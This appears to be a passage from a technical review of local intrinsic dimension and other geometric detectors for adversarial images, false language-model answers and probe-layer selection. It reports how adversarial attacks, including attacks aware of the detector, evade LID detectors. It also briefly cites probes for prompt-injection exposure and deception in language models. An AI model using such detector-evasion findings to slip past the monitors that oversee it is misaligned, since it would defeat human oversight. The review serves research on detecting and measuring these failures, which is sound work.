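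The algorithm as printed draws each attacked image's neighbours from the batch that contains the image's unaltered original, which a deployed detector would not have. With 20 neighbours, including an original at 1% of the distance to the farthest neighbour would lower an estimate of 20 to about 3.6. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore exclude the original from the neighbours.

Ma and colleagues tested the detector against four attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The fast gradient attack changes the image in one step. The basic iterative attack takes many smaller steps and either stops at the first misclassification or continues for 50 steps. The saliency attack changes a few influential pixels at a time. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.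 The two baselines were a kernel density score and an uncertainty score, which measures how much the classifier's output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the researchers trained the detector only on fast gradient images.

| Attack | Kernel density | Uncertainty | Both baselines | LID | LID, trained on fast gradient |
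|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Iterative, stops at first error | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Saliency | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

LID had the highest AUROC in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack, although the margin was sometimes under one point. It also transferred from the simplest attack to the others with only moderate losses.

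The uncertainty score transferred well to most attacks, but after training on fast gradient images, its AUROC on the 50-step attack was 0.03. That attack pushes images so far past the decision boundary that the classifier becomes more certain about them than about ordinary images. The score still separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction, so its AUROC is 0.97 when the detector is trained on the 50-step attack itself. A detector trained on one attack can therefore learn a rule that is backwards for another.

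It is also unclear how much LID improves detection beyond what the classifier's confidence achieves. For Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, the LID estimates separated attacked from ordinary images best at the final layer, which outputs the class probabilities. Ma and colleagues used a setting of this attack that accepts an image as soon as the wrong class narrowly beats the right one. The classifier is probably almost undecided about such images, so its top probability alone might identify many of them. Ma and colleagues did not include that probability among their baselines.

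LID also missed many attacks at low false positive rates, even when its AUROC was high. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes an attribution-based detector, tested LID on other CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a ResNet, LID had an AUROC of 0.99 on Carlini–Wagner images but caught only 55% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. At 5%, it caught 98%. With a DenseNet, its AUROC was 0.96, and it caught 30% and 79% at the same two rates.

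### Confident attacks and attacks made on another model

The Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence setting is how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others before the attack accepts an image. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, raised it from zero, the value that Ma and colleagues used. They trained a separate detector for each of five settings, which should favour the detector, and then one detector on a mixture of all five.

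They also made adversarial images using a different classifier and showed them to the original one. The detector had again trained on attacks on the original classifier with the same confidence setting. The table gives the results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

| Confidence setting | Detected, same setting in training | Detected, mixed settings in training | Made on another model: detected | Made on another model: classified correctly |
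|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 1% | 96% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 10% | 95% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 16% | 91% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 17% | 88% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 84% |

The AUROC fell less than the detection rate, from 0.99 at a setting of 0 to 0.83 at 40. Another attack, EAD, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels, was hard to detect even at a setting of 0. The detector caught 43% of the images from one version of EAD and 65% from the other.

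Training on a mixture did not help with high-confidence images and halved the detection rate for the lowest-confidence ones, which Lu and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that LID varies across layers differently for images just past the decision boundary than for those far beyond it. Logistic regression separates attacked from ordinary images with a single plane, which may not suit both patterns.

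The low detection rates for images made on another model call for caution, because most of those CIFAR-10 images did not mislead the classifier. On MNIST, images with a confidence setting of 40 misled it about 95% of the time, yet the detector caught only 36% of them.

The attacks in all these tests did not take the detector into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attackers knew about the detector, and it classified 97% of their images as benign, almost the same rate as for unaltered images (98%).

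### Keeping each neighbour's contribution

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023) argue in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* that the LID formula discards useful information when it adds up the logarithms of the distance ratios. For example, request A's first four neighbours were at distances from 0.80 to 0.97, and its fifth was at 1.00. A request with four neighbours at 0.893 and a fifth at 1.00 would have the same estimate, although its neighbours are spaced quite differently.

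Their method, multiLID, therefore keeps every term

−ln(rᵢ/rₖ)

as a separate feature. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, this gives 260 features per image instead of 13. They also replace logistic regression with a random forest, which can learn curved boundaries.

MultiLID had an AUROC of 1.00 in all 30 combinations of six attacks and five classifiers (two for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet). The ordinary LID detector did well on many of them, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.66 for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The improvement came mainly from keeping the terms separate, since logistic regression on the multiLID features already had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every combination.

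Perfect scores call for some caution. Each test set had 400 images, and even zero false alarms among 400 ordinary images would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. Lorenz and colleagues also use the batch procedure of Ma and colleagues. If the batches included the unaltered originals, a detector with a separate feature for each neighbour could learn to recognise when an image's original is nearby, which would make the task much easier than in deployment. This may explain part of the result, and an experiment with separate reference images would settle whether it does.

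Lorenz and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, because they evaluated each attack separately and with fixed settings. Their transfer tests support this caution. With one of the two classifiers, a plain LID detector that used logistic regression and was trained on fast gradient images from CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.50 on each of the other five attacks. Ma and colleagues had found 0.82 to 0.93 in a similar test. An AUROC of exactly 0.50 suggests the detector gave nearly all images the same score, so a difference in scaling may explain the gap. Ma and colleagues rescaled the features of each new attack to fit the training data, which a deployed detector could not do without knowing which images came from the attack.

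On ImageNet, Lorenz and colleagues trained the plain LID detector on DeepFool images and tested it on three other attacks: the basic iterative attack, its variant PGD, and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Its AUROCs were 0.01 or less, meaning that it ranked almost every ordinary image as more suspicious than the attacked ones. When they trained it on each of those three attacks instead, its AUROC was 1.00. The three attacks changed the LID values very clearly, but in a different way from DeepFool.

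A random forest trained on the same LID values transferred better, but its decision threshold often did not. After training on PGD images from ImageNet, it ranked Carlini–Wagner images above ordinary ones 96% of the time but classified only 50% of the images correctly. An operator would need examples of the new attack to choose a usable threshold, and would not have them for an unknown attack.

Lorenz and colleagues report that multiLID transfers well in both directions among the basic iterative attack, PGD and AutoAttack, and between DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The attacks within each group are closely related. AutoAttack includes two variants of PGD, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both minimise the change to the image. Transfer between fast gradient and Carlini–Wagner failed on ImageNet.

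### Vision-language models and other data

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended these detectors from image classifiers to models that match images with text, testing four geometric scores. The models included CLIP, which represents the image and the text separately, and ALBEF and TCL, which also combine the two in a further network. Their representations were more anisotropic than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

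On CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all four scores had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on five datasets. The table gives the results for ALBEF on ImageNet, where detection was harder. MCM is a confidence score based on how strongly the image matches its best label.

| Score | Attack on the image representation | Attack on the combined representation |
|---|---|---|
| MCM (confidence) | 0.92 | 0.63 |
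| LID | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Mean distance to 10 neighbours | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | above 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Kernel density | 0.97 | 0.67 |

LID did no better than confidence on the first attack, and Mahalanobis distance did better than LID on both, even though the LID detector had two advantages. It used many layers, including layers in the network that combines image and text, and it used a logistic regression trained on attacked images. The other geometric scores used only the image encoder's output and a threshold. On CLIP, however, geometry clearly added information beyond confidence. MCM's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was below 0.45, while all four geometric scores reached 1.00.

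Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that attacked representations are farther, on average, from random ordinary ones. The proof assumes that attacks move representations more than three times as far from the data surface as any ordinary representation lies. This does not always seem to hold. When they used TCL to match photographs with captions and attacked its combined representation, neighbour distance had AUROCs of about 0.33, so the attacked images were usually closer to the reference images than ordinary ones were. LID had AUROCs of about 0.84 in the same test, perhaps because it also used the combined representation. Attackers who knew the detector lowered most of the AUROCs, in one case to below chance.

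Similar measurements exist for speech and text. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) compares adversarial changes to speech recordings with harmless changes of equal strength, which serve the same purpose as the noisy copies in the original detector. For language models, *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that the LID of individual words did not distinguish adversarial prompts, but the LID of the whole prompt averaged 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. For images, *GradID* (2025) measures the dimension of gradients instead of representations and predicts that it will be lower for adversarial images, so even in theory a high dimension is not a general sign of an attack.

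### Attacked inputs and wrong outputs

A reliability flag has to predict whether the classifier is wrong, which is not the same as whether the input is attacked or novel. Detectors can clearly learn to recognize known attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that LID marks unreliable inputs. Ma and colleagues discarded every image that the classifier got wrong before any attack. On CIFAR-10, this removed about 15% of the test images, and these are the errors that a flag would have to find in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues also started from correctly classified images.

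The images that Lu and colleagues made using another model allow a rough test of the detector as a reliability flag, because the classifier got some of them right and some wrong. With a confidence setting of 40 on CIFAR-10, it misclassified about 16% of them. The reported rates imply that the detector flagged 38% of these errors and 14% of the correctly classified images. It therefore caught about twice as many errors as random flagging would at the same rate, but the classifier had got roughly two thirds of the flagged images right.

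The multiLID features can also separate groups of images whose differences are unrelated to a classifier's errors. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses them to distinguish real images from generated ones, with representations from an untrained ResNet-18. An untrained network has no reliable predictions to tell apart from unreliable ones, so here the features must reflect differences between the images themselves.

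## Detecting false answers from language models

Language models often state false answers as fluently as true ones, so a score that picks out the false ones would be useful. In the first tests, false answers had higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than true ones, and LID predicted errors slightly better than the usual confidence scores. In a later test with other questions and settings, true and false answers had almost the same LID. Distance measures fitted to labelled true and false answers do much better, but mostly on the kind of data they were fitted to.

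### High dimension as a sign of a false answer

Fan Yin, Jayanth Srinivasa and Kai-Wei Chang proposed using local intrinsic dimension to detect false answers in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They suggest that true answers resemble human text, which has a regular structure and so varies in few directions. They expect false answers to have a higher dimension because they mix the human-written prompt with the model's invention. But a true answer also continues a human prompt, so the explanation works only if true answers resemble human text more closely than false ones do.

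To test the effect of mixing, Yin and colleagues gave Llama-2 the start of a correct answer and let it write the rest. When asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model had answered "John Cusack", with an estimate of 5.1 at the last token. The estimate for the correct answer, "James Coburn", was 4.8. When given only "James", the model completed it as "James Garner", and the estimate was 7.0. The mixed answer had the highest final estimate in all five of the paper's printed examples, which fits the hypothesis, but five selected examples are weak evidence.

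The main experiment used two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The models wrote free-form answers, and an answer counted as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. For each answer, Yin and colleagues took the last token's vector at the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension estimate. They then found its 500 nearest neighbours among the dataset's other answers, true and false together, so the score needs no truth labels.

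They tried the plain maximum-likelihood estimate and a version corrected for uneven density. The correction repeats the estimate on random resamples of the reference set, using different numbers of neighbours. It then fits a polynomial to the estimates as a function of the distance to the farthest neighbour, and takes the polynomial's value at distance zero as the corrected estimate.

The table gives AUROCs for the smaller model. The entropy column shows the best of three scores computed from the probabilities of ten sampled answers. One of the scores, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning. The trained classifier is a small neural network fitted to the representations of 3,000 labelled answers.

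| Dataset | Best entropy score | Trained classifier | LID, plain | LID, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TyDiQA | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

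Without examples in the prompt, corrected LID beat semantic entropy by an average of 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. With five examples, it beat the best entropy score by at most 0.01, and semantic entropy did better for the larger model on HotpotQA. However, LID takes less compute because it does not require sampling extra answers.

The estimate uses 500 neighbours, a quarter of the reference set, so it is not very local. The AUROC was highest when the neighbourhood approached the whole set. At that point, the plain estimate is 1 divided by the gap between the logarithm of the largest distance and the average logarithm of all the distances. It therefore measures how similar an answer's distances to all the other answers are, which reflects isolation more than local dimension.

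Yin and colleagues also took the neighbours from a different dataset than the one they were testing. For the larger model, the AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.77, compared with about 0.75 when the neighbours came from the same dataset. The method therefore ranks answers about as well with a different reference set, but a threshold might not transfer. Plain LID averaged 14.5 for true answers on CoQA and 12.4 for false answers on TriviaQA. A threshold between them would flag the average true answer on CoQA and accept the average false one on TriviaQA.

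Length could also explain part of the result. Domenichelli and colleagues found that the length and style of a text affect its dimension estimate, and a rule based on overlapping words tends to mark long answers as false. When Yin and colleagues instead labelled answers using a model that detects whether one text implies another, the AUROC was still 0.74 on CoQA and 0.78 on TriviaQA, so the overlap rule alone does not explain the signal. They did not compare true and false answers of similar length.

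### A re-test on supplied answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how 11 language models represent correct and incorrect answers, and re-tested LID on nine of them. The AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, although they let the score count high or low values as suspicious, whichever suited each model better. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Yin and colleagues | Re-test by Cho and colleagues |
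|---|---|---|
| Answers | Written by the model | Supplied with the dataset |
| Questions | Four question-answering datasets | TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions |
| Models | Llama-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Nine models, 124 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Neighbours | 500 | 20 |
| Density correction | With and without | Without |
| AUROC | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

Using 20 neighbours instead of 500 makes each estimate noisier, but that probably explains only part of the gap. On TriviaQA, plain LID averaged 9.4 for true answers and 12.4 for false ones. If the logarithms of the estimates follow normal distributions, the extra random error at 20 neighbours would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.70. Twenty neighbours also cover a much smaller region than 500, so the two scores may measure different things.

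The source of the answers probably matters more, because people wrote both the true and the false answers in TruthfulQA. Neither kind mixes human text with text invented by a model, so the original hypothesis gives little reason to expect their LID to differ. The re-test shows that LID does not detect falsehood as such, but did not test whether LID detects a model's own mistakes.

TruthfulQA also supplies a true and a false answer to every question, so the two groups cover the same topics at the same difficulty. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the false answers came from questions the model could not answer. If LID is higher for obscure questions, it would separate true from false answers in their data but not in TruthfulQA's pairs. Such a score would reflect the obscurity of the question rather than the truth of the answer, but it could still be a useful flag because models make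 more mistakes on obscure questions.

Yin and colleagues held the question fixed in one comparison, on TriviaQA, where the reference answers had lower estimates than the model's false answers. However, the neighbours came from a set of correct answers, and the comparison was also between human and machine text, so the difference may not be due to truthfulness. A better test would sample several answers to each question from one model and compare the true ones with the false ones.

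TruthfulQA, whose questions target errors that models make confidently, is also unusually hard for methods that don't use labels. On four models, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True), the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is correct. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, where Cho and colleagues did not test LID.

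### Dimension measured by an image generator

In the experiments so far, the estimate depends on which other answers are in the reference set. Sobieski and colleagues instead compute their estimate from the generator itself, a diffusion model, using its error in predicting added noise. They suggest that generated images contain errors where the model has learned spurious extra directions of variation, such as the number of fingers.

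They generated 128 images of hands and asked people to mark those with missing, extra or deformed fingers. High LID identified the malformed hands better than two other scores, one of which measures how much the model's prediction of the final image changes during generation. LID needs no labels, but they used the labelled images to choose its noise level and to tune the score based on changing predictions, so both may do worse on new images.

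Sobieski and colleagues then changed the generation process to lower the LID of images in which it was high. According to human annotators who did not know which method had produced each image, the share of malformed hands fell from 29% to 9%, and the share of malformed faces from 8% to 4%. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it also moves images towards more typical examples, so the improvement may come partly from avoiding improbable images. It also reduced errors on two-dimensional artificial data that already vary in both available directions, where spurious extra dimensions cannot be the cause.

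Low LID can also be a warning. Ross and colleagues (2025), cited by Sobieski and colleagues, found that LID drops sharply for images a diffusion model has memorised from its training data. Flagging faults at both extremes would require an upper and a lower threshold.

Those thresholds would be hard to set for a general-purpose generator. Sobieski and colleagues point out that a correct hand in front of an elaborate background may have the same LID as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, their method lowered the share of malformed images from 77% to 53% in a test on 64 images, but no single setting worked for every case they tried. Thresholds may be just as hard to set for a language model that answers many kinds of question.

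### Distance to the average true and false answer

Labels make a large difference on the TruthfulQA representations where LID failed. Cho and colleagues use partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels, to reduce each representation to a few coordinates. They then compute the mean μ_c of the correct answers and the mean μ_i of the incorrect ones, and score a new answer x by

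exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / [exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖)].

The score is above one half when x is closer to the mean of the correct answers. With eight coordinates, this method had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94 on the nine models, about the same as a trained linear probe. Across all 11 models, a probe on the reduced representations worked best with two to eight coordinates.

The method is a kind of linear probe, because the points at equal distance from the two means form a plane. Its direction comes from the difference between the means. This explains why it detects false answers about as well as a trained truth probe, and why it is unlikely to show which of that probe's classifications are wrong.

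The representations of true and false answers differ mainly in location. In one comparison, the ratio of the two groups' local densities had an AUROC of 0.70, while a linear probe had 0.77. Most of the signal was present before partial least squares. Without that step, distance to the two group means still gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 when Cho and colleagues standardised the coordinates first. The same distance measure gave only 0.47 on GPT-2's raw vectors, where a few coordinates dominate distances.

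A few dozen labels give much of the benefit. On Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.78 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. Another method works without labels by looking for a direction in which the two answers to a question receive opposite scores. It reached 0.80 and 0.85 on two 7-billion-parameter models, but only 0.54 and 0.61 on two versions of GPT-2. It needs paired answers, which a deployed monitor does not normally have.

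The distance score's advantage over the model's own confidence, P(True), also depends on the questions. For Qwen2-7B, the distance score outperformed P(True) by 0.93 to 0.48 on TruthfulQA and by 0.97 to 0.95 on the science questions of SciQ, but did slightly worse on CommonsenseQA, at 0.91 against 0.93.

The labelled direction transfers poorly. When Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone, the AUROC averaged 0.39 to 0.66 across three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models they tested.

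Switching from supplied to generated answers can worsen detection similarly. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC was 0.96 for supplied answers but 0.69 for answers that Qwen2-7B selected. The scores of 0.78 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.70 to 0.79 that Yin and colleagues obtained on generated text.

### Scoring every token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, apply Mahalanobis distance to generated answers. Their method has the following steps:

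1. The model answers a set of training prompts, and an automatic measure grades each answer against a reference.
2. At every layer, the method computes the mean and covariance of the token vectors from the good answers only.
3. For a new answer, it computes each token's squared Mahalanobis distance and averages over the tokens, which gives one number per layer. A relative version subtracts the distance to a background collection of generated text.
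4. A linear regression, trained on a separate part of the graded answers, combines the layers into one score. It can also include the probability that the model assigned to the whole answer.

The method uses grades both to choose the good answers and to train the regression. Without grades, and with one average vector per answer, Mahalanobis distance was usually no better than rejecting answers at random. Using individual tokens instead helped on nearly every dataset. Restricting the reference set to good answers helped further, most of all on TruthfulQA and the medical dataset MedQUAD.

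The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama-3.1-8B with the relative distance. This ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the last column, the training data came only from other datasets.

| Dataset | Answer probability alone | Trained geometric score | Both | Both, new dataset |
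|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (summaries) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On MMLU and MedQUAD, combining the geometric score with the answer's probability detects false answers much better than using probability alone. But the geometric score by itself can do worse than probability. On TriviaQA it scored 0.39, compared with 0.69 for probability alone and 0.70 for the two combined.

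The combined score did worse than the answer's probability alone on two of the new datasets, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a hybrid that combines the two scores without feeding the probability into the regression. It was more dependable on new datasets, scoring 0.77 on MMLU and 0.64 on SciQ. On the other three datasets in the table, it scored within about 0.01 of the answer's probability alone, so the geometry added almost nothing. Both methods added 5% to 8% to the model's running time, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers.

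### Deciding when to abstain

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, measure how a token's representation changes across a model's layers. They focus on the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and which earlier research identifies as the main store of a model's factual knowledge. For each generated token, they record how much these blocks contribute to the representation, how far the vector rotates at each step, and its angles to the average directions for correct and incorrect answers. For a 32-layer model, this gives 252 numbers per token.

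The method needs graded answers at several stages. It uses a reference set of them to compute the average directions and to estimate the means and covariances of the 252 numbers, separately for correct and incorrect answers. It then computes a token's Mahalanobis distance to each group. A set of decision trees, trained on additional graded answers, turns the two distances and the token's original probability into a calibrated confidence. Half of each dataset served as the reference set and another 30% as training data for the trees.

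The final step sets a threshold on a separate calibration set so that the model answers a chosen share of questions. Xu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers it gives:

(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n.

Here n is the number of calibration questions, c is the number the model gets right, 1 − α is the share of questions it should answer, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. Suppose the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and the company wants it to answer half of them. If 75% of the correct answers pass, the bound is about 75%. With a useless score, only half would pass and the bound would be about 50%. The guarantee is approximate because the formula treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy. In this example, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

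The bound works with any uncertainty score, but using the geometry lets more correct answers through. Compared with perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, it raised the AUROC in all 18 combinations of three models and six datasets, by about 0.11 on average. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC rose from between 0.60 and 0.66 to between 0.80 and 0.88. The models wrote these answers themselves, so labelled geometry can work on generated text when the training answers are also generated.

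Xu and colleagues checked whether the trained decision trees alone could explain the improvement by training them on perplexity and other simple scores, which often made those scores worse. They did not compare their method with a linear probe trained on the same graded answers, so the gain may come from training on the model's internal activity with labels rather than from these particular geometric measurements. They also tested the token-level Mahalanobis score of Vazhentsev and colleagues without its trained regression and got AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.71, which suggests that much of that method's success depends on the regression.

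Xu and colleagues report no test on a dataset left out of training. The derivation of the bound assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. If a company calibrates the system on general trivia and its users then ask about medicine, the model may answer more or fewer questions than intended, and its accuracy may fall below the bound.

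## Choosing a layer or checkpoint by its geometry

A developer has to choose a layer when training a single probe, and which saved copy (checkpoint) to keep when fine-tuning a model. Geometric measures could help with both choices because they need no labels. For detecting false answers, a rule based on intrinsic dimension picks a layer about as well as training a probe on every layer does. But training them takes only about half a minute, so the rule saves little time. In a few small fine-tuning experiments, a falling dimension has accompanied better generalisation.

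### Why the choice of layer matters

Early layers mostly represent individual words, later ones combine them with their context, and the last ones prepare to predict the next token. A probe works best at the depth where the model has computed the property of interest and hasn't yet discarded it, and that depth varies. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes on 25 models and 13 datasets. An early layer was best in 61% of runs when the probe read the average of all token vectors, while a late layer was best in 67% when it read a special summary token.

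The best layer also differs between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing planted instructions. Across eight models, the best depth ranged from very early to much later, and the range of good layers was broad in some models and narrow in others.

The choice of layer sometimes matters little. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B with different settings, and the layer explained 2.7% of the variance in performance while the system prompt explained 71%. However, the paper compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so early layers might have done much worse.

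Searching every layer takes little computation because one pass of a text through the model produces the text's representations at every layer. For 10,000 answers and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, a developer has to store about 1.3 billion numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Wang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to train a small neural network on each of the 32 layers, compared with 10 seconds to estimate the dimension of each.

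### The first-peak rule

Wang and colleagues call their rule the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension. It works as follows:

1. At every layer, take one vector per answer, normally that of the answer's last token.
2. Estimate one dimension d(ℓ) for each layer ℓ with TwoNN, which uses the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours.
3. Find the peaks, meaning layers with a higher estimate than the layers just before and after them.
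4. Starting with the shallowest peak, look ahead at the next w layers, or as many as remain. Discard the peak if the estimates rise without interruption from layer ℓ + 1 to the end of this window and finish above d(ℓ).
5. Choose the earliest peak that survives, or the shallowest peak if none does.

Suppose a 12-layer model has these estimates:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
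|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 16 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With w = 3, the rule discards layer 2 because the next three estimates rise from 9 to 11 to 13 and end above 10. Layer 6 passes because the estimates after it fall, so the rule chooses it. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would give layer 11 instead.

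A longer window does not always make the rule stricter. With w = 5, the window after layer 2 includes the drop from 15 to 14, which interrupts the rise, so the rule selects layer 2. Wang and colleagues used w = 7 for most models and w = 3 for the smallest. Their results barely changed with w, except on one dataset, so their models probably had few small early peaks like this one.

They chose the first peak because many of their models had a second, often higher, peak near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects surface details that return as the model predicts the next word. But Osman and colleagues traced a similar late peak to clusters of the same word breaking up. The position of the peak can also depend on the estimator. Domenichelli and colleagues compared three layers of Qwen2.5-7B and found that expected simplex skewness was highest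 or levelled off at the intermediate layer, while an estimator based on distances among the neighbours was highest at the late layer.

### Comparison with other criteria

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on answers that five models gave to questions from five datasets. Their probe was a small neural network that they trained on 9,000 answers labelled true or false, with another 1,000 for validation. They compared several ways to choose its layer:

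- RankMe measures how evenly the vectors spread over directions. It is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the k-th singular value's share of the total, and it equals m if m directions have equal singular values and the rest have none. It resembles the spectral entropy in the earlier discussion of layer profiles, but uses singular values instead of variances and does not subtract the mean. The rule chooses the layer with the highest value.
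- Curvature follows the vectors from one token to the next and averages the angle between successive steps. The rule chooses the layer with the straightest path.
- Two gradient criteria measure how strongly the validation data would change the probe's weights, relative to their size, and how consistent those changes are across examples. Both need labels.
- Validation loss trains a probe once on every layer and chooses the layer with the lowest loss, so it amounts to an exhaustive search.

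The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets. For the last two rows, the researchers cut each answer off after its first sentence.

| Criterion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.702 |
| Gradient size | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
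| Gradient consistency | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.632 | 0.615 | 0.636 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.648 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| First peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Validation loss, first sentence | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.832 | 0.780 |
| First peak, first sentence | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.834 | 0.786 |

Choosing the first peak was clearly better than choosing the highest dimension, by 0.03 to 0.06, and better than using RankMe or either gradient criterion. Without truncation, its average advantage over validation loss was less than 0.002.

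The rule also did better on average than the common practice of probing the last layer, and it usually came close to the best layer. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the chosen layer and the three layers on each side of it. On all five datasets, the chosen layer's AUROC was within about 0.002 of the highest of the seven. They did not compare the rule with a fixed middle layer, although they note that other researchers often use one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from measuring the dimension and how much from avoiding the earliest and latest layers.

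The rule had a larger advantage over validation loss in detecting unfaithful summaries. Its average AUROC on two datasets was 0.608 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.591 and 0.712 for validation loss. Random error from about 1,000 validation examples is unlikely to explain the whole gap for Mistral. The gap may also arise because the layer with the lowest loss does not always rank answers best, in which case choosing by validation AUROC might close it.

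### The larger gain from truncation

Cutting off the output after the first sentence usually helped more than choosing a better layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept generating text after it had answered, up to the 30-token limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, for example, it named the Ozark Mountains and kept repeating this. The last token's vector then partly reflects the repetition, so the vector at the end of the first sentence reflects the answer more closely.

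Truncation raised this model's AUROC by 0.15 with the first-peak rule. For Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, the gain was only 0.016. Truncation helped about as much when the layer was chosen by validation loss, so the benefit does not depend on choosing the layer by geometry.

Truncation hardly changed the estimated dimension at the chosen layers, but it made true answers easier to separate from false ones. This shows that dimension does not measure how easily a probe can separate them.

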